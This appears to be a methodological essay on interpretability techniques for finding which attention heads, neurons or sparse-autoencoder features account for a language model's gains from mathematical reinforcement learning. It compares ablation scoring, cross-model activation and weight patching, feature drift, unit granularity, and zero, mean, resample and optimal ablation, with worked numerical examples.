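Better inputs would avoid the problem. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes corrupted prompts that keep the format and length of the clean ones but change a fact or a rule, so that a different next step becomes correct. In mathematics, one could change a single number in the math question.

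### Contrasting hard problems with trivial ones

In CircuitLens, Chen and colleagues ablated each head directly. They wrote 50 olympiad-style problems and 50 trivial ones, such as a single addition, and kept both apart from their training and evaluation data. They then set one head's output to zero at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text of each group. If the loss rises by $\Delta_r$ on the hard problems and by $\Delta_t$ on the trivial ones, the head's score is:

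$$s = \Delta_r - 0.5\,\Delta_t$$

Chen and colleagues subtract one increase from the other because a head that matters for one group usually matters for the other. Across the 784 heads, the two increases had a correlation of about 0.75. They ran the scan three times with different samples of problems, and 47 heads ranked among the top every time. They excluded one of these, in the first layer, because ablating it did extreme damage on both groups. The other 46 were spread across 21 of the model's 28 layers.

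Repeating the scan was good practice, and the list was fairly stable. But subtracting only half of $\Delta_t$ can let general-purpose heads onto the list. A head whose ablation raises both losses by 0.10 scores 0.05, the same as a head whose ablation raises the loss by 0.05 on hard problems and has no effect on trivial ones. The head they removed by hand had the highest score, almost five times that of the runner-up, even though it was plainly not specific to hard mathematics. Subtracting all of $\Delta_t$ would be stricter, but it would also change the list. The overlap between the two lists is 0.69, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list.

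Chen and colleagues scanned only the base model, which is the more serious limitation for the ablation test. Their score measures which heads matter for *hard* mathematics before any RL, so ablating those heads unsurprisingly ruined the base model as well.

They also ran an experiment that resembles the gain score. One of their RL models, trained on problems that engaged the 46 heads least, had outperformed another trained on random problems. Ablating the 46 heads in both models reduced this advantage by 1.2 to 2.0 points on three benchmarks, removing essentially all of it. They then repeated the ablation with six random sets of heads, matched by layer. On two of the three benchmarks, two of the random sets reduced the advantage by more than the 46 heads did. Without these controls, the result would have looked like good evidence that the 46 heads were responsible for the advantage.

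To adapt the method to the gain, one could also scan the RL model and subtract each head's base score from its RL score. This would take little computing, since the scan needs no generated solutions. All three rounds took about eight hours on one GPU. However, the loss on a fixed text is only a proxy for solving problems.

### Swapping activity or weights between the two models

*Cross-model activation patching* replaces a component's activity with its activity in the other model, rather than disabling the component. The experimenter runs the same text through both models and overwrites one head's output in the RL model with that head's output in the base model. If accuracy falls, the RL model was relying on something that training had changed, either in that head or earlier in the model. Patching the RL model's output into the base model shows whether the change is enough to produce part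 of the gain.

Swapping is the most direct of the four methods. If the number-copying head does the same thing in both models, swapping its activity has no effect, so the search excludes the head without any subtraction.

The technique is already established for studying fine-tuned models. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Prakash and colleagues used it in 2024 to show that fine-tuning on mathematics had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had for keeping track of the entities in a text.

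Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to mathematical RL in the experiment that removed 75% of the gain. They had the original model answer 128 training prompts in non-thinking mode, then passed each answer through the model twice, once after the thinking-mode prompt and once after the non-thinking-mode prompt. Because the answer was the same, any difference in activity had to come from the mode. The average difference gave one direction, and they added the seven directions that captured the most remaining variation. These eight directions define the part of each layer's activity that they swapped while the RL model wrote its solutions. The reverse swap transferred a considerable share of the gain to the original model.

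This is strong evidence for an explanation that Zhu and colleagues had chosen in advance, but they did not search for whatever carried the gain. In the middle layer, RL had moved the model's average activity 56% of the way towards thinking mode, but about as far in other directions. The swap also affects whole layers, so the experiment doesn't produce a list of components to ablate. Better candidates are a small set of heads that they found by other means. These heads read the empty block that marks non-thinking mode, and the change RL produced passes through them.

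Activity can also differ at a head just because its input differs. Suppose RL changes a neuron in layer 5, and an unchanged head in layer 20 passes the result on. Swapping the activity of that head will make it look decisive. To find where training made its changes, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, swapped weights instead. They copied the trained model's weights for one head or neuron into the base model, left all the others alone, and calculated how much of the difference between the models this restored:

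$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with trained weights for } c,\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}{F(\text{trained},\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}\right]$$

Here $F$ measures the behaviour on input $x$. For mathematics, it could be the probability of the correct answer. A score of 0.3 means that the component's new weights alone restore 30% of the difference. Sun and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and used $F$ to measure how closely the model's internal state matched a direction associated with following the instruction. Their weight swaps pointed to components in early layers, which appear to supply the signal. Heads in the middle layers then gather it and pass it on.

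A head that only passes the signal on still belongs in the math gain set for the ablation test, because disabling it would remove the gain. Running both kinds of swap distinguishes these heads from the ones that RL improved. Exact weight swaps are too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Sun and colleagues estimated the effects of neurons by multiplying each weight's change during training by the sensitivity of $F$ to that weight.

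A changed component may also need other changed components to work. Zhou tested for this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another, in all four combinations. The measure was how strongly the combined model preferred the trained model's next token to the base model's, at the first point where the two disagreed. If $\Delta_B$ is the effect of installing the trained late layers on top of the base model's early layers, and $\Delta_D$ is their effect on top of the trained early layers, then the interaction is:

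$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

The effect of a fine-tuned model's late layers can depend on whether they follow its own early layers or the base model's. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the effect was almost the same either way (3.28 and 3.43 logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens). But for five instruction-tuned models, the late layers had an average effect of 2.44 logits after their own early layers and only 0.76 after the base model's. An experimenter who swapped those late layers into the base model would have seen less than a third of their effect.

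It is still unclear which pattern mathematical RL follows, because none of these models had RL on mathematics alone. It is therefore best to swap components in both directions, individually and in groups.

All swaps assume that the two models use the residual stream in the same way, so that the 500th number in the list means the same thing in both. Zhou checked this by finding the rotation that best aligned the two models' activity and applying it before the swap. The average interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. The assumption should be at least as safe after RL, which usually changes a model less than fine-tuning does.

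### Ranking learned features by how much they change

Two separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. To follow features through training, Du and colleagues pooled activity from the base model and all RL checkpoints, trained one dictionary on it, and then kept that dictionary fixed. They ranked each feature $f$ by its *drift*, the change in its average activity $\bar a_f$ between the base model and the final checkpoint $T$:

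$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

The change was concentrated in about ten features and was greatest near the output. The feature that grew most responds to arithmetic operators, but most of the other top features respond to paragraph breaks, the start of new steps, and the marks around formulas. When Du and colleagues instead looked for features that rose along with the reward, they again found mostly formatting features.

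Ranking components by change alone will tend to fill the math gain set with ones that handle formatting. One reason is that formatting changes first and most. About 86% of the total growth in feature activity happened in the first 50 of 600 steps. Another reason is that Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could easily have missed a feature that matters only in the middle of a calculation.

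The ranking also depends on the training algorithm. The features that grew most under GRPO overlapped by only 0.28 with those that grew most under REINFORCE, another RL algorithm. For the features that shrank most, the overlap between the two algorithms was 0.61.

To find the arithmetic features whose ablation lowered GSM8K scores but left logical deduction alone, Du and colleagues had to go beyond drift. They required each feature to meet four conditions:

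- It is highly active in the base model's rare correct solutions.
- It distinguishes hard mathematics problems from trivial ones.
- RL amplified it on four mathematics benchmarks.
- It is prominent late in the solution.

Ablating this set also lowered lenient accuracy on MATH-500 from 20.8% to 11.7%, while ablating a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point.

These features are clearly needed for arithmetic, but their link to the gain is less certain. Their activity stays high while the RL model writes a solution but fades in the base model, which supports a link. However, forcing them to stay active in the base model recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gain. The features may need other changes to be useful, as with the late layers in Zhou's experiment. Ablating them in the base model as well would give a gain score and do much to settle the question.

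### The gain may not have a small set behind it

All four methods rank the components, and some will rank highest even if they account for little of the gain.

*Ghost Heads Across Training* follows the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training, and reinforcement learning. At each stage, the researchers patched heads and measured the effect in two ways. The greedy measure is whether patching a head restores the model's first-choice answer. The distributional measure is how far patching shifts the probabilities of all possible answers. The two measures agreed for most components, but some heads, which the paper calls *ghost heads*, had a large effect on the greedy measure and almost none on the distributional one.

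A near tie can produce a ghost head. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31%, a tiny change can put the correct answer first. The greedy measure counts this as a complete recovery, although the model has hardly changed. Ghost heads were most common just after the training objective changed, and became rarer as each stage went on. Experimenters comparing checkpoints from around such a change should therefore use the distributional measure or a pass rate over many samples. The greedy and distributional measures disagreed in the same way in three model families.

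Reinforcement learning (RL) did not restore the ghost heads. It made OLMo's first answer correct more often without increasing the share of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. Two tests, one measuring the model's sensitivity to noise and one using a verifier to rerank its answers, indicated that RL had made diffuse changes across the whole model rather than reorganizing particular circuits.

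If that is typical, no small set of heads will have a large gain score, and ablating enough heads to remove the gain will probably disable the model in general. This is consistent with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, since a change can lie along a few directions in the residual stream and still come from small contributions by hundreds of heads. But an experimenter may find no math gain set made of heads. Ablating the top 50 on coding problems anyway would reveal little about why coding improved.

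### Selection and testing need separate problems

Suppose none of a model's 784 heads has any effect on mathematics, and the measured drop for each head has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 46 heads with the largest drops will still show an average drop of about 4 points, because the experimenter picked heads whose errors happened to be large. On a fresh set of problems, their average drop would be about zero. Real heads do have effects, but selection exaggerates them in the same way.

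Studies differ in whether they use separate data to find components and to test them. Chen and colleagues kept their selection problems apart from the evaluation data, and Zhu and colleagues built their subspace from training prompts and tested it on AIME. Park and colleagues used AIME 2024 both to build their circuits and to report ablation results. Du and colleagues also used the same benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, to choose their arithmetic features and to test them.

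Such overlap matters even more when comparing subjects. Selecting components on the same mathematics problems that later serve as the test inflates the drop in mathematics but not the drops in coding and logic, so the components look more specific to mathematics than they are. This could explain part of the contrast Du and colleagues found between arithmetic and logic, but probably not most of it, since ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect on arithmetic.

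The experimenter should divide the mathematics problems into three groups before starting. The first is used to rank the components, the second to decide how many to keep by calculating the gain score for sets of different sizes, and the third only to measure the final gain score. Problems that differ only in their names and numbers should go into the same group, because otherwise different groups would contain essentially the same problems. Coding and logic problems should not be used to select the components or the size of the set, because a set chosen for its effect on coding can no longer show whether the components behind the mathematical gain also support coding.

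## Should one ablate heads, layers, neurons or features?

The size of the ablated unit can determine whether mathematics and coding appear to depend on the same components. An experiment that ablates attention heads and MLP blocks will probably find many shared components, while one that ablates single neurons in the same model will probably find few.

A whole layer is the coarsest unit to ablate. In Gemma 2 2B, a small 26-layer model from Google, zeroing one layer removes 8 attention heads and 9,216 MLP neurons, and almost any task will need at least one of them.

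### The same tasks at two sizes

Li and Subramani compared the two sizes in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, two sets of multiple-choice science questions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model should complete a sentence like "Matthew and Robert went out, and Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew".

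They built and tested a circuit for each task in three steps:

1. On each of 1,000 problems, they scored every unit with an attribution method and kept the top 10%.
2. They kept the units that appeared in at least half of these 1,000 lists. This is the task's *consensus circuit*.
3. They set those units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new problems.

They did this with two attribution methods, EAP-IG (which Park and colleagues also used) and relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the same difference in activity by a sensitivity calculated through a simplified, linear version of the model.

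To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points that task $A$ loses when the experimenter ablates the circuit for task $B$. With $n$ tasks, the *specificity gap* for task $A$ is:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 55 points without the other tasks' circuits, its gap is 5. The gap compares the effects of different circuits on the same task, so a task that breaks easily doesn't get a large gap for that reason alone. Using the gap in the test requires circuits for coding, logic and the control task as well as for mathematics.

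| Units | Method | Average specificity gap (points) | Share of one problem's circuit that the consensus circuit covers (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

The results for heads and blocks suggest that addition and science questions use the same parts of the model, but the results for neurons suggest that they mostly don't. Even the 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models had gaps close to zero.

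The models are small and these tasks need only short answers, so the gaps could differ for long solutions. The one logic task is also weak evidence, because some models scored little better than guessing.

### Why large units overlap

Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because EAP-IG gives MLP blocks high scores and there are few of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for addition consists of 24 of the 26 blocks and no heads. It shares about 20 units with the average circuit for another task, but 24 blocks picked at random would share about as many, because the other circuits also contain most of the blocks. Zeroing nearly every block probably ruins the model for any task, and the two remaining blocks are too few for a random control set of the same type.

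Llama-3.2-3B is a less extreme case. MLP blocks make up only 4% of its components, yet they account for 14 of the 17 that appear in all six circuits. The other three are attention heads. One directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little. Another directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. It seems to attend to whatever the question is about. Finding that such a head supports both arithmetic and logic would not show that the two share a method of reasoning.

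In Li and Subramani's experiments, the attribution method also affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared units as a fraction of all units in either circuit). For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of 0.23. A finding that mathematics and coding share components should therefore be confirmed with a second attribution method.

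Another reason for overlap is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if they point 120 degrees apart, though they interfere somewhat. A block can therefore hold one feature used only for mathematics and another used only for coding. Ablating the block removes both, so performance drops in both subjects even though they share no feature.

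Units can also serve several functions without superposition, as the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two features can fit into two dimensions without interference, but if they lie at 45 degrees to the two neurons, each neuron will respond to both. Ablating neurons instead of blocks therefore reduces accidental overlap but doesn't eliminate it.

Ablating whole heads and blocks can still reveal specificity. Li and Subramani also ablated only the heads and blocks that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the components exclusive to a task's circuit were not clearly specific to that task. Addition is the closest of the six to the mathematics in RL training, so a set of heads specific to that mathematics is at least possible.

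### Why small units separate

A consensus circuit of neurons covers only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical problem, and the rest vary from problem to problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that many of the neurons behind arithmetic respond to narrow patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. For example, a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 will be missing from the math gain set if the mathematics problems rarely have such results, even if the coding problems often do and the model adds numbers in the same way in both subjects.

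Selecting units that recur across problems can also miss the units that determine the answer. When Li and Subramani ablated the consensus circuit of neurons for IOI, accuracy stayed the same. Ablating the 256 learned features that recurred across IOI sentences in Gemma 2 2B likewise left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each sentence's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences. A math gain set of recurring features could similarly represent the layout of a mathematics problem.

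Features and neurons had similar average specificity gaps in Gemma 2 2B, at 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy, compared with −0.2% for heads and blocks. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. They were also more consistent across addition problems, where the consensus circuit covered 41% of a typical problem's features and 4% of its neurons.

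But features have problems too. A larger dictionary tends to split one feature into several narrower ones. A feature for addition could become one for addition in prose and another for addition in code, which would hide what the two subjects share. The dictionary also reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly. In Li and Subramani's experiment, it missed between 6% and 53% of the variation, depending on the layer. They added the missing part back and left it alone during the ablation, so any information in it survived. Coding might then seem not to need a feature because part of the same information was still available.

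Neurons are the better choice for a first experiment. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons almost completely accounted for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. With RelP, circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of features. Neurons also need no dictionary, and each neuron in the base model has an exact counterpart in the RL model. Features are more useful afterwards for working out what the important neurons represent.

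Small units can still reveal sharing between tasks. Han and colleagues found such sharing within formal reasoning when they ablated neurons across 46 tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) examined circuits made of single numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP modules, using a small network that performed ten operations on strings, such as copying or reversing them. Similar operations had overlapping circuits, and the circuits for repeating a string or swapping its ends could also copy a string. However, this network learned only string operations, and a general language model has many more ways to do similar jobs with different neurons.

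A low overlap score can still be well above chance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 1% of MLP neurons for sums in digits with those for sums in words, across 13 models. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, while two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Median accuracy fell in the same order, from 36.4% in English to 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English words were also better at the English sums.

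### Does a shared component mean a shared algorithm?

If the same heads matter for mathematics and coding, the model may be using one method for both, or those heads may matter for most tasks.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, argue for the first reading for two simple tasks in GPT-2 Medium, IOI and Colored Objects. In Colored Objects, the model reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were the same. The steps were also similar. Early heads detect that a word has appeared twice, middle heads use this to set where the model attends, and "mover" heads copy the answer.

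Li and Subramani reply that such overlap cannot show which reading is right, since their own circuits of heads and blocks overlapped even for unrelated tasks. But they grant that models may generalise by reusing components. A model that can apply the same retrieval step to names, colours and variables doesn't have to learn it separately for each. If so, a component is worth studying because many tasks need it.

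The reply is right about overlap on its own, but Merullo and colleagues have more evidence than that. In a task about choosing a later year, they found that only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit also belonged to the IOI circuit, so most of the IOI heads are not needed for every task. They also tested a prediction about three "inhibition" heads, which steer the mover heads away from wrong names in IOI. In Colored Objects, these heads were active but gave no useful signal. Forcing them and one other head to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%.

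The rise in accuracy is limited evidence, because the researchers' intervention gave the heads information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. As expected from the IOI circuit, these heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. An ablation would have shown only that performance falls.

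A model can also use the same algorithm with different components. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task in larger models, the tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet many of these top heads in GPT-2 XL were mover heads. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so finding separate heads for mathematics and coding would not prove that the model uses different algorithms for them.

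### Testing for the same variable

Finding that a component carries the same variable, such as the running total, in both domains would be better evidence for a shared algorithm. One can test this by copying the component's activity from a problem in one domain into a problem in the other.

Naganna and colleagues did something close to this with arithmetic in Llama-3-8B. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and identified the neurons that mattered in all three formats. For calculations that the model got right as code but wrong as symbols, they copied the activity of these neurons from the code run to the symbol run. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Using the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

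This is good evidence that the model represents the answer the same way across formats, but weaker evidence that it calculates the answer the same way. The neurons were in the second half of the network, at the position where the model gives its answer. By layer 19, a simple linear probe could already read the answer there more than half the time, so the copied activity may have contained the finished answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its comparison of two yes/no tasks, where the shared components might combine the evidence or only process the answer.

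Copying an intermediate value avoids this problem. Suppose that in a word problem, Tom starts with 5 apples, gets 7 more and gives away 3. The running total after the first step is 12. A short program sets a variable to 4, adds 3 and prints twice the result, so its intermediate value is 7 and its output is 14. The experimenter copies the component's activity from the point where the word problem reaches 12 to the point where the program reaches 7. If the model then predicts an output of 24, the component carries the running total in both. The model cannot have copied 24 from the word problem, because the answer there is 9.

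Two checks would make the result more convincing. Copying from a word problem whose running total is also 7 should leave the output at 14. Repeating the swap in the base model would show whether the component already carried the total before mathematical RL. Even a successful swap shows only that the model represents the total in the same way in both domains. Showing that it also calculates the total in the same way would require tracing the earlier components that produce it.

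### Two sizes and a sweep

The best approach is to ablate at two sizes, heads and neurons, and report both results. Whole layers and sets of many MLP blocks are too coarse, for the reasons above. But heads and neurons are in different parts of the network, so their results may differ for reasons other than size. Also ablating one or two whole MLP blocks would help to separate the effects of size and location.

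An experiment also needs to test several numbers of units, because an experimenter who tests only one could choose, even by accident, the one that gives the more interesting result. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the neuron gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%. In Naganna and colleagues' arithmetic study, the overlap between formats was highest at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined.

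It's better to compare head and neuron ablations at equal damage to the mathematical gain than at equal percentages, because ablating 10% of heads and 10% of neurons can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose mathematical RL added 20 points in mathematics and 10 in coding, and ablating either 15 heads or 600 neurons removes half of the mathematical gain. If ablating the heads also removes 4 points of the coding gain, but ablating the neurons removes only 1, the two ablations lead to different conclusions about how much the coding gain depends on components behind the mathematical gain. Plotting the loss in coding against the loss in mathematics, with one curve for heads and one for neurons, would show whether this difference holds throughout the sweep.

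Results that go against the bias of the unit are the most informative. If ablating a small set of neurons removes the gain in both mathematics and coding but spares the control task, that is strong evidence that the two domains share components. If ablating heads removes the mathematics gain but not the coding gain, that is good evidence of separation, though weaker in a large model with spare heads. Most likely, the heads will suggest sharing and the neurons will suggest separation. The ablations would then leave the question open, and the experimenter should move intermediate values between the two domains before claiming that they share a way of reasoning.

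## Should the removed activity be replaced by zero, a mean or a resampled value?

Disabling a component means replacing its output with another value, even if that value is zero, because later layers still read whatever is in the residual stream. The replacement can do harm by removing information the model needed or by adding false information. Only the first kind of harm shows that coding depends on the math gain set.

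### The options

Let $a_t(x)$ be a component's output at token position $t$ on input $x$, and let the reference set $R$ contain $N$ inputs. Each method replaces $a_t(x)$ with another value $\tilde a_t$.

*Zero ablation* is the simplest: $\tilde a_t = 0$.

*Mean ablation* uses the component's average over the reference set. The experimenter can take one average over all tokens, or a separate average for each position:

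$$\bar a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x' \in R}\frac{1}{T_{x'}}\sum_{t} a_t(x') \qquad\qquad \bar a_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x' \in R} a_t(x')$$

Here $T_{x'}$ is the number of tokens in $x'$. The per-position version makes sense only if the token at a given position plays the same role in every input, which is true of IOI sentences built from one template but rarely true of programs.

*Resample ablation* uses the component's value on another input, chosen at random from the reference set: $\tilde a_t = a_t(x')$.

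*Counterfactual ablation* replaces a component's activation with its value on a partner input $\pi(x)$, which is nearly identical to $x$ but has a different correct answer: $\tilde a_t = a_t(\pi(x))$. For example, the partner of "132 − 129 =" might be "130 − 129 =". *Counterfactual mean ablation* instead uses the component's average activation over the partners of many inputs.

Finally, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose looking for the constant that does the least damage:

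$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x' \in R} D\big(M(x'),\; M(x';\, a)\big)$$

$M(x')$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x'; a)$ is its prediction with the component held at $a$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so the method, called *optimal ablation*, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

To see what each method removes, it helps to follow Park and colleagues and split the activity into an average and a deviation that depends on the input:

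$$a_t(x) = \bar a_t + d_t(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the average activity and the input's deviation from it. Replacing activity with the per-position mean removes only the deviation, while using the overall mean also removes any pattern that depends on position alone. Resampling swaps in the deviation from another input. Counterfactual ablation swaps in the deviation from a paired input, so whatever the two inputs have in common remains. Optimal ablation removes the deviation and sets the average to the level that works best for the later layers.

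### One component, five replacements

Suppose a mathematics problem has two possible answers, A and B, which are correct equally often. A component writes $5 + s$, where $s$ is $+1$ when A is right and $-1$ when B is right. The model's preference for A over B is:

$$p = (\text{component's output} - 5) + 0.5\,s$$

The last term is evidence from elsewhere in the network. The model answers A if $p$ is positive and B if it is negative.

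With the component intact, $p = 1.5\,s$ and the model is always right. The replacements have very different effects:

- **Zero:** $p = -5 + 0.5\,s$, which is $-4.5$ or $-5.5$. The model always answers B and is right half the time.
- **Mean:** the component writes 5, so $p = 0.5\,s$. The model is always right.
- **Resample:** the component writes $5 + s'$, where $s'$ belongs to some other problem. Now $p = s' + 0.5\,s$, and the model follows $s'$, which is right half the time.
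- **Counterfactual:** the component writes $5 - s$, so $p = -0.5\,s$. The model is always wrong.
- **Optimal:** any constant between 4.5 and 5.5 keeps accuracy at 100%. If $D$ treats A and B alike, the best constant is 5, the same as the mean.

Zero ablation does damage here that has little to do with $s$. The later layers subtract 5 because the component always supplied about 5, so zeroing it makes their result about 5 too low.

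The mean-ablation result is also a little misleading, because the model still gets every problem right but its preference is only a third as strong. If $p$ is the log-odds of A and the model samples its answers, the pass rate falls from 82% to 62%.

### The reference set should come from the target task

In a hypothetical coding task with two possible answers, the same component always writes 5. The model chooses using only the other evidence, so $p = 0.5\,s$ and the model is always right. The coding task doesn't use the signal that the component carries in mathematics.

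| Replacement | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Mean over the task's own inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Value from a random mathematics input | 50% | 50% |
| Value from a random coding input | 100% | 100% |
| Value from a counterfactual partner | 0% | 100% |

Under zero ablation, accuracy falls to 50% in both mathematics and coding, so an experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two domains share the component. Resampling from mathematics inputs leads to the same mistake. It inserts a 4 or 6, which the component never writes on coding problems, and this value outweighs the evidence the model was using. Resampling from coding inputs puts back a 5 and does not reduce coding accuracy.

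The reference set that supplies the replacement values should therefore come from the target task, with coding problems used for coding, logic puzzles for logic, and control problems for the control task. Reusing the mathematics problems, which the experimenter has already run to find the math gain set, can itself produce the effect the test is meant to detect.

In this example, a mean over mathematics inputs would not harm coding, but only because A and B are equally common. If A were right in 80% of the reference problems, the mean would be 5.6. Then $p = 0.6 + 0.5\,s$ would always be positive, and the model would answer A to every coding problem.

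A small reference set can cause the same error by chance. Five mathematics inputs chosen at random have a 37.5% chance of splitting 4–1 or 5–0, which puts the mean far enough from 5 to halve accuracy. With a hundred inputs, the chance of such an uneven split is negligible. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a known circuit for IOI in GPT-2 by replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean. The more sentences they averaged over, the better the circuit seemed to perform.

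The reference set can also be too narrow. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across that set. If every reference problem asks for a sorting program, a component that detects sorting problems produces the same output on all of them, and the ablation does not change it. The set should cover the same range of problems as the test, in the same format, without including the test problems.

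Replacing activity with its mean can also hide an effect of RL, because RL may have changed the mean itself. Suppose the component wrote $3 + s$ on mathematics before RL. Then $p = -2 + 1.5\,s$, which is always negative, so the base model always answers B and scores 50%. RL raises the 3 to a 5, and accuracy rises to 100%. If we replace the component's activity with its mean in each model, the RL model still scores 100% and the base model still scores 50%. The gap between the models is unchanged, so the experimenter would conclude that the gain does not depend on this component, even though RL changed nothing else in the network.

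This is a realistic worry, since Zhu and colleagues found that RL had shifted their model's average activity towards thinking mode. Mean ablation and resampling would both leave such a shift in place, but replacing the RL model's activity with the base model's would undo it.

### Losing information and receiving false information

Li and Janson call the two kinds of harm *deletion* and *spoofing*. Their example is a classifier that has only two possible inputs and distinguishes them using a single component. If the component's information is removed, the best prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns a probability of 100% to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

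Spoofing can also occur when the inserted value contradicts the outputs of other components, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training. If the math gain set contains many heads and the experimenter resamples each one from a different problem, their values will contradict one another as well as the rest of the network. It's better to take all of their values from the same reference input.

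Optimal ablation replaces a component's activity with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, and is meant to isolate the effect of deleting the component's information. Like zero, mean and resample ablation, it inserts a value unrelated to the current input, so all four methods remove the same information. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random, so its expected loss is the average of the losses from those constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. If another method does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must come from the value it inserted.

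Li and Janson measured this extra damage by ablating each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling, and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Mean ablation is therefore the best of the three common methods on this measure, but about two thirds of the loss it causes for a typical component is still spoofing.

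The method can also affect how concentrated a mechanism appears to be. Li and Janson looked for the layers that GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They removed the information about the subject by either adding random noise to its tokens, an older method, or replacing them with an optimal constant. They then restored the original activity in five neighbouring attention layers at a time. With noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and a stretch of layers in the middle of the network recovered 7.0% on average. With the optimal constant, these figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. If the mathematical gain appears to be spread thinly over the whole network, the method may be part of the reason.

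Optimal ablation also has a weakness. Because its constants are trained, they can help the model as well as avoid harming it. Li and Janson concede that training might activate mechanisms the model had not been using for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since a network would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms.

That reply is less convincing for reasoning models. Much of the effect of mathematical RL may be to bring out abilities that the base model already had. A math gain set of 46 heads, each writing 128 numbers, would give the experimenter 5,888 numbers to train. Training them could well restore an answer format or a habit of writing at length, which would make the ablation appear harmless. The training objective offers some protection because it rewards predictions close to the intact model's rather than correct answers. But when the intact model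 is the RL model, the objective favours constants that restore that model's habits. Optimal ablation is therefore most useful as a lower estimate of how much the model needs a component.

### Does the choice change which components seem to matter?

Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit has no meaning apart from the method used to find it: "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

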